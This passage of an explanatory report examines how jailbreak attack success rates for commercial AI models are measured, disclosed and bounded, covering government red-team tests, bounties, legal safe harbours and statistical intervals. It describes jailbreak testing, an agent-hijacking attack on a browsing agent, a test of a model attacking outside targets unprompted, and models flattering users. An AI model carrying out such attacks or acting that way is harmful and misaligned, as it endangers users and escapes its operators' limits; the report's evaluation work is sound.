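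Two models can rank in opposite orders depending on whether they are compared by the hours needed to find a jailbreak or by the jailbreak's success rate. Suppose an expert takes one hour to find a jailbreak that works on 60% of requests to Model A, and ten hours to find one that works on 95% of requests to Model B. Model B is harder to break, but an attacker who has broken it gets help with a larger share of requests.

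The time also depends on the expert. The ten-minute result in the last row came from a public attack that AISI already knew, so it partly measures how quickly the team recognised an old weakness. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve. If AISI's team has got better since 2025, a model that takes the team five hours to break today is more robust than one that took five hours then.

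Chance matters too, since a second search might take much more or less time than the first. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If one search takes six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search runs from about 1.6 to 237 hours. Under the same assumption, the chance that searches on two equally robust models differ by a factor of r or more is

2 / (1 + r),

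which is about 6% for a factor of 30, the gap between ten minutes and five hours. This probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because experts don't search blindly and Davies's round figures may reflect more than one test. But small differences in hours, such as four against six, are very weak evidence that one model is safer. Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones.

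### Which results carry a model's name

AISI names closed models when it tests their capabilities, as in its blog posts on the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Developers often remove safeguards for these tests. AISI says in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it disabled the cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't reflect public deployment. It also switched off the cybersecurity classifiers for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which tests whether the model attacks outside targets without being told to.

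Capability tests can produce percentages that look like jailbreak rates. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of expert-level hacking tasks with five tries at each. This measures the model's skill, and a model with strong safeguards could score just as high.

AISI has been less willing to name models when it compares their safeguards. In May 2024, it published the rates at which five models complied with harmful requests under attack, but identified the models only by colour. Davies also gave his times without naming the models. The named results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 described earlier come from the developers' system cards, so each developer chose how to summarise AISI's findings about its own product.

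In September 2025, AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, published a jailbreak rate for a named model, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1-0528. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for CAISI's American reference models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation. But early access to a closed American model depends on its developer, which may make AISI and CAISI more cautious about publishing an unflattering comparison. The two sometimes publish together, as in their July 2026 assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

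CAISI's published work with OpenAI mostly addresses questions other than how often jailbreaks succeed. For GPT-5.5, its experts used the launch version and switched to one with fewer refusals when the first refused. This is a good way to measure ability, but it can't produce a refusal rate. In 2025, CAISI also attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web for its user. It combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about 50% of the time. That figure is not a jailbreak rate, because the attack was against the user, whose logged-in accounts the attacker could have taken over. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

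### Testing without an invitation

Academics and journalists can buy access to the same models, but the terms generally forbid jailbreak tests. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking without its prior authorisation, and OpenAI's terms prohibited users from bypassing its safety mitigations. xAI made an exception for official red-teamers and others with its approval. Google banned attempts to get round its safety filters but said it might make exceptions for scientific or educational work.

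A tester who goes ahead risks the stricter checks and suspensions described earlier, or a ban. These measures make sense for real attackers, but an automated system may not be able to distinguish researchers from attackers. A ban can also end a test before the tester has collected a usable sample. This is one reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models. As a result, published outside tests may overrepresent services that enforce their rules less strictly.

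American researchers also face some legal uncertainty. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on the trustworthiness of AI systems from a copyright rule. It reasoned that many of the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, didn't come from that rule.

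A bounty gives researchers permission to test a closed model, but it can also restrict what they publish. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

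The secrecy keeps working jailbreaks from real attackers. It also lets the developer decide whether to disclose how many people took part, how many attempts they made and how close they came. As with Anthropic's bounty on Claude Fable 5, "no universal jailbreak" is much stronger evidence after 100,000 attempts than after 100, and a participant under such an agreement couldn't disclose the number of attempts.

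### Legal protection for good-faith testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments from developers to address these obstacles. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vet the researchers, or by giving them a fair appeal after a suspension.

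One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well, because a developer could still sue anyone who broke the conditions. Protecting accounts is harder, because the developer must decide whether to cut someone off before knowing how they will use the answers. Independent vetting would help, but it would exclude some capable testers who don't belong to an institution.

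In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues borrowed more from software security. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected company. The shared centre would suit jailbreaks well because one technique often works on several developers' models, and a bounty normally informs only the company that runs it.

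Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

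The most detailed commitment is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to give enough independent evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing.

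The evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, other than in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk.

The promise would let an evaluator publish an unflattering attack success rate without the developer's approval. But it covers only evaluators the developer has admitted under the code, so a researcher who just opens an account and starts testing can't rely on it.

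### What the law requires developers to publish

The EU code and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, require developers to disclose safety information, but neither requires them to publish attack success rates.

| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
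| Public | Summaries of the developer's safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The safety framework, plus a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Regulator only | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models |
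| Public attack success rate | Not required | Not required |

The AI Act requires developers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The code adds that safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and the full model report must include evaluation results. The EU's AI Office may therefore receive attack success rates that the public never sees. The public summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and a developer can remove details that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

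Under SB 53, a developer could satisfy the duty to summarise results by stating that its safeguards reduced a catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that rule doesn't require it to publish a number.

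SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A jailbreak that produces harassment or ordinary fraud would normally fall far below that threshold. Even a universal jailbreak isn't automatically a critical safety incident, because the definition mostly requires that harm has occurred. A developer could therefore learn of a jailbreak like the ones AISI found and have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

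### How much detail to release

The reasons for not publishing the prompts and safeguard designs from developers' own tests also apply to AISI's findings. A jailbreak may be unsafe to publish even after the developer fixes it, since AISI expected to find jailbreaks similar to the ones OpenAI had just mitigated.

Publishing basic facts, such as how many requests AISI tried and which safeguards were on, carries much less risk. OpenAI already publishes more revealing figures. For example, it reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples in a difficult internal test.

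A developer might reply that publishing even a bare success rate encourages attacks on the weakest product. That concern is reasonable while a serious jailbreak still works, and it is a good reason to delay publication, as the EU code does with its 30 business days. It is a weaker reason never to publish the rate, because attackers can test the products themselves, while a buyer who follows the terms of service can't.

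Companies could start by disclosing more about fixes that no outsider has confirmed. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI could say whether AISI ever retested the final safeguards and whether AISI's jailbreak still worked against them. If it did, OpenAI would have reason to fix the problem before saying so. OpenAI could answer both questions without publishing any prompts.

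## How to bound a claim about one commercial deployment

Until developers disclose more, buyers must rely on figures like Cisco's. Suppose an insurer runs a customer-service assistant on GPT-5.4, and a manager reads that multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 succeed 24.68% of the time. Before putting that number in a risk assessment, the insurer needs to know which system it describes, how precise it is, whether it applies to its assistant, and how long it stays usable.

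### What Cisco tested, and when

The figure comes from the report Conley and Chang published on 27 May 2026. It is the share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded, according to Cisco's existing labels, against GPT-5.4 with no product built around it.

The report doesn't give test dates or an exact model version. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used an API version called gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. If Cisco used the same version, it probably ran its tests between 5 March and 27 May.

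### An interval for 24.68%

Cisco made about 466 multi-turn attacks per model on average, and 115 successes in 466 attacks is 24.68%. Another 466 attacks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate, so the figure needs an interval.

The simplest formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when successes are rare. If no attack succeeds, p is 0 and the interval has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the true rate is 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, and its ends are

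[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.2468 and n = 466, the interval runs from 21.0% to 28.8%, a margin of about 4 points.

That calculation assumes 466 independent attacks, but Cisco made them in only about 97 conversations per model. Once a model has accepted a role or answered a borderline question, the next attack in that conversation may be more likely to succeed. Five successes in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence than five successes in separate ones.

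Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If each conversation contains m attacks, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks in the same conversation, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here m is about 4.8. Cisco's report doesn't give ρ, but the interval can be calculated for several values:

| Correlation within a conversation, ρ | Effective sample | 95% interval for GPT-5.4 |
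|---|---|---|
| 0 (attacks are independent) | 466 | 21.0% to 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 161 | 18.7% to 31.9% |
| 1 (all succeed or fail together) | 97 | 17.2% to 34.1% |

The margin in the last row is nearly 9 points, more than twice the margin in the first. A careful reader without the raw data should use the last row. Someone who has the data can do better by resampling whole conversations at random thousands of times and recording how much the rate varies. Wang and colleagues did this with benchmark questions, keeping repeated answers to the same question together.

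The choice of independent unit can determine whether the data show a difference between two models. Cisco's multi-turn attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 16.20%, 8.5 points below GPT-5.4's. If attacks are independent, the 95% interval for that gap is about 3 to 14 points, so Claude did better. If only conversations are independent, the interval is about −3 to 20 points, and the two models could be equally vulnerable. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is 13.5 points, and its interval excludes zero under either assumption.

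These intervals cover only chance, not mistakes in the labels.

### No successes in five attacks

The insurer may care most about one kind of harm and look for that category in Cisco's results. Most of the rates for one model in one category are based on only five attacks, so they can only be multiples of 20%. Conley and Chang warn against reading those rates as precise.

Suppose a cell shows 0%. If the true rate is p, five independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^5. The largest true rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

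1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

If five attacks all fail, we can conclude only that the true success rate is below about 45%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three would give 60%, but it is accurate only for larger samples. One success in five isn't much more informative, since its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 62%.

The limit could be weaker than 45%. Most cells contain five attacks and an average conversation contains about 4.8, so the attacks in one cell may all come from a single conversation. If they also succeed or fail together, the cell counts as only one observation, and the limit rises to 95%.

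Some cells will also show 0% by chance. If GPT-5.4's true rate were 24.68% in every category, about a quarter of its five-attack cells would show no successes (0.753^5 ≈ 0.24). Those zeros would not be evidence that GPT-5.4 resists attacks better in those categories.

### Errors in the labels

The next step is to correct the rate for the judge's errors, using the earlier formula. Cisco's figure can't be corrected this way because the report gives no true or false positive rate for its labels.

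The insurer can still check how much label errors might change the rate. If the labels caught 90% of real successes and counted 10% of failures as successes, the true rate behind 24.68% would be about 18%. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured for FAR.AI's judge, it would be about 30%. With a false positive rate of 25%, every recorded success could be a mistake. These examples show that label errors could move the rate by as much as sampling error does, but they are not estimates for Cisco, since error rates differ between judges and between models.

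Cisco could check its labels with fairly little work by having people read all 115 recorded successes and a random sample of the 351 recorded failures. If 5% of the sampled failures were actually successes, the 351 would contain about 18 successes. Until someone does this check, the accurate claim is that Cisco labeled 24.68% of attacks as successes.

### When an API rate is an upper bound

The insurer's customers use an assistant built on GPT-5.4, with its own settings and filters. Sometimes an API result does set a limit for a product. Suppose the product uses the same model version and settings, and adds only a filter that can block answers. An attack on the product then succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer and the filter lets it through. The probability of both can't be higher than the probability of the first, so

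product rate ≤ API rate, for the same attacks.

With the wider interval and no label errors, the product's rate on Cisco's attacks would be at most about 34%.

This limit is exact only for prompts fixed in advance, but Cisco's attackers adapted to the model's replies. If a filter blocks the third message, an adaptive attacker will change the fourth, and the new message might work where the original conversation would have failed.

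Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. An attack success rate from OpenAI's API could therefore be an upper bound for Azure if nothing else differs, but a rate from Azure isn't an upper bound for OpenAI's API.

Most products add more than a filter, and many of the additions can help an attacker:

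| Addition | How it could raise the success rate |
|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to answer every customer question fully may weaken refusals. |
| Tools | Search may supply harmful details that the model didn't know. |
| Memory | Text from an earlier conversation may prepare the model for the next attack. |
| Files | An attacker can put the request in a document or image, which the API test may not have tried. |
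| Routing | A less robust model may answer some messages. |

Tools deserve particular care because models sometimes treat tool results as more authoritative than what the user types, as Timm and colleagues point out. ChatGPT also has apps that run inside a conversation. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes an interface that lets such an app post a message into the chat, which the model reads and responds to. A test that sends plain messages through the API doesn't include this channel.

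The insurer's assistant has a system prompt and can look up policies, so Cisco's 24.68% sets no upper limit for it.

### How much API and product results differ

Wang and colleagues provide the most careful evidence on the size of the gap between the API and the chat websites. From March to May 2026, they sent identical questions to seven systems, including GPT-5.4, through the API and through the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, within seconds of each other. They turned off memory, and they turned off tools where they could.

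All seven systems scored lower on the websites than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest average gap, 4.6 points, and on one test of common-sense reading the gap was 19 points. The average correlation between the API and website rankings was only 0.52.

Wang and colleagues tried to imitate the websites of five of the systems by adding their publicly circulated system prompts to API requests. This reduced the average gap, ignoring its direction, only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and reasoning settings didn't reliably close the gap either.

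None of the nine tests comparing the website and API measured jailbreaks, and the two may have run different versions of each model. The results are a strong reason not to assume that an API's attack success rate also applies to the website, but they can't show whether ChatGPT's rate is higher or lower than Cisco's figure for the API.

In a smaller study of refusals, *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their websites and APIs in October 2025. According to the study's GPT-4o judge, the websites moderated 18% of answers for both models, while the APIs moderated 13% for GPT-5 and 9% for Gemini. These results are consistent with consumer products being stricter. But GPT-5's difference of five statements in 100 could easily be chance, the AI judges agreed only weakly with people about moderation, and the statements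 were plain requests without jailbreaks.

Other kinds of unwanted behaviour have been more common through the API in some comparisons and in the consumer interface in others. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more in the interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that three of four models flattered users more in the consumer interface. On one of its measures, however, DeepSeek's rate was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the interface.

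The gap can also appear while the model's name stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning rated a pseudo-scientific claim at about 75 both through the API and on the web. In a later round, the API rating was still 75, but the web rating had fallen, mostly to zero.

The insurer will therefore have to test its own assistant, with permission from the companies whose terms apply. If the true rate is near 25%, it needs about 290 independent conversations for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, or about 70 for 10 points. It should run them in the languages its customers use. In a separate study of more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues found evasive replies and similar soft moderation in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones.

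### One success and many failures

A confirmed jailbreak proves that one deployment had a weakness on one date. This doesn't require a large sample, because a single working attack refutes the claim that none exists. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which CNAS (2026) dates to April 2026, proves that the version AISI tested had such a weakness.

To confirm a jailbreak, the tester should keep the full response and the version identifier returned with it, show that the model refuses the plain request, have a person check that the answer helps with the goal, and repeat the attack in a new session. If the attack works only once in 50 repeats, it still counts as a success, but the tester should also report the 49 failures.

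Failed attacks are much weaker evidence, because they put an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks drawn in the same way. Cisco's 351 failed attacks don't show that GPT-5.4 would always refuse to help with the same goals, because a different attack might have worked. They are also no evidence about kinds of harm that Cisco didn't test, and Davies reported that the same model can take far longer to jailbreak for some harms than for others.

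Even extensive red-teaming doesn't show that a model can't be jailbroken. According to SC Media, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, yet at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day of its release. The red-teaming could still have prevented many other jailbreaks. The outside groups only had to find one that the red-teamers had missed or that OpenAI hadn't fixed.

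### Changes behind a commercial API

Even a sound result describes a system that its developer can change the next day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public measurement of how often this happens. The study tracked 189 API endpoints (a model as one provider serves it) for more than four months, sending each the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities the model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the provider has changed the model, its instructions, or the software or hardware running it.

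The study found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Only three involved closed models, one at xAI and two at Azure. It found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

The monitored OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, which is reassuring, but the record covers only 6.9 endpoint-years. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/6.9, or 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a 20% chance of changing within six months. The monitoring also ended before GPT-5.4 came out.

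More importantly for jailbreaks, the method would probably miss a change to a separate safety filter. A filter could become much stricter about malware but still ignore the letter "x", and the model's probabilities would stay the same. The evidence that OpenAI's models didn't change is therefore not evidence about its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, says its classifiers might change in response to feedback.

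Buyers can't rely on developers to announce every change. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed the public documents of nine developers with APIs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI:

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes which dated version each general model name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
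| Discloses the dated version running in its chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |
| Lets outsiders confirm that a safety evaluation describes the model being served | 0 of 9 |

A general model name can refer to many systems. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Using a dated version avoids that problem, but the filters can still change, and outsiders have to trust the developer that the model itself is the same. Better evidence is technically possible. For example, the hosting company Replicate gives each deployment an identifier calculated from its contents, so a tester can check later whether anything has changed.

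### How quickly developers patch jailbreaks

No developer appears to publish how long it usually takes to fix a reported jailbreak, so outsiders have only individual cases. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the Amazon report led to Claude Fable 5's withdrawal, but this was an emergency with the product off the market. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, but those were partly ordinary software bugs.

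*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes a hypothetical developer that patches every 24 hours, so nobody should quote that as a typical speed. Slow reporting can further delay patches. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by someone who had found many jailbreaks, argues that outside researchers need better channels for reporting them.

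A patch may also fix less than it seems to. If it blocks only exact copies of popular jailbreaks, last year's prompts might all fail when retested, even though reworded versions still succeed.

Attackers change their methods as well. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks to estimate which prompts were popular each day, and found that new prompts repeatedly displaced older ones. An attack set that was representative in May might not be by December, even if the model hasn't changed.

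### Setting an expiry date

A result should expire after a fixed number of days, or sooner if there is a new model version, an announced change to the safeguards, or a change to the product's own prompt, tools or routing. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring developers to disclose changes to components such as classifiers and system prompts. A buyer can use the same changes to decide when to retest.

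No study establishes the right number of days, but 90 is a reasonable default. At 0.43 changes per year, the chance of a change in 90 days is about 10%, and at the average rate of 0.86 it is about 19%. By this rule Cisco's figure expired no later than 25 August 2026. It is still a useful record of how GPT-5.4 performed in the spring, but the insurer shouldn't present it as a current rate.

Regular checks can catch changes sooner. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends that companies block a model update until it passes tests for their main risks. For unannounced changes, the insurer could rerun a small fixed set of attacks every week.

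A recheck of the deployment would need to allow for ordinary variation between runs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two runs of the same question on GPT-5.4 Thinking were both right or both wrong 96.5% of the time through the API, but only 90.9% of the time on the website. If a few attacks that had failed now succeeded, that would not prove that anything had changed. A larger shift would be a reason to repeat the full test.

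### Untested cells

If nobody has tested a kind of attack against a deployment, the attack's success rate there could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A blank cell in a comparison table therefore shouldn't count as zero or be filled in with the row's average.

An untested category matters when a buyer combines categories into one overall rate. Suppose an insurer gives fraud 40% of the weight in its risk assessment, nobody has tested fraud, and the attack success rate for everything else is 24.68%. The tested categories contribute 0.6 × 24.68%, or 14.8 percentage points. Fraud could add from 0 to 40 points, so the overall rate is between 14.8% and 54.8%, even before allowing for sampling error.

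The obvious way to narrow this range is to borrow a figure from a similar model. Developers often reuse training methods and filters, so the idea isn't silly. Conley and Chang's multi-turn results allow a simple check, because they include pairs of related models for which both rates are known:

| Cell to fill | Borrowed from | Borrowed rate | Measured rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
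| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% | 13.36% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 23.50% | 24.68% | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | 16.20% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.18% | 24.68% | −12.5 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Amazon Nova Lite | 28.87% | 7.89% | +21.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Same model, reasoning off | 88.30% | 43.47% | +44.8 |

The previous version's attack success rate was a good estimate for GPT-5.4 and both Claude models, but a very poor one for Nova. Using the rate of a smaller model in the same family would have underestimated GPT-5.4's rate by half. The largest error came from borrowing the rate of the same model with one setting changed. Someone with only the borrowed rate could not have told whether it was accurate.

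Two versions of a model can also have similar overall rates when the newer one improves in some domains and gets worse in others. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology but had a comparable or greater number of universal jailbreaks in every other domain.

Borrowed figures are still useful for deciding what to test first. If the insurer upgrades from GPT-5.4 to a model that nobody has tested, 24.68% is a sensible first guess for planning the size of the test, but the new model's cell in the results table should stay blank.

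### Six claims, rewritten

| Common claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "Attackers can jailbreak GPT-5.4 25% of the time." | In tests published on 27 May 2026, Cisco's labels recorded success in 24.68% of about 466 multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4. The 95% interval is 17% to 34% if conversations are the independent units, with no correction for label errors. |
| "GPT-5.4 has a 0% success rate in this category." | None of five attacks succeeded. The true rate could be as high as 45%, or higher if the attacks shared a conversation. |
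| "ChatGPT has a 25% attack success rate." | Cisco tested GPT-5.4 without a product around it. Its result sets neither an upper nor a lower limit for ChatGPT. |
| "Claude is safer than GPT." | In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks succeeded less often on Claude Opus 4.5 than on GPT-5.4, by 13.5 points. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could be chance. |
| "Nobody can jailbreak Claude Fable 5." | In the week of 13 July 2026, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API. The test didn't include adaptive attacks. |
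| "Anyone can jailbreak GPT-5.5 in six hours." | In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for the version they had. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. |

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes or repeats an attack success rate for a commercial deployment should state:

- the exact model version, the product or API, and the first and last test dates
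- the country, language, account type and reasoning level
- which filters, tools, files, memory and routing were on, and who wrote the system prompt
- where the goals and attacks came from, and how many tries each goal got
- the number of successes, attempts, conversations and goals
- the interval, and which of those units it treats as independent
- the judge's error rates on this model, or the words "not corrected for judge error"
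- how the tester scored blocked, empty, unfinished and rerouted answers
- which kinds of attack and harm nobody tested
- the date on which the result expires, and the changes that would end it sooner
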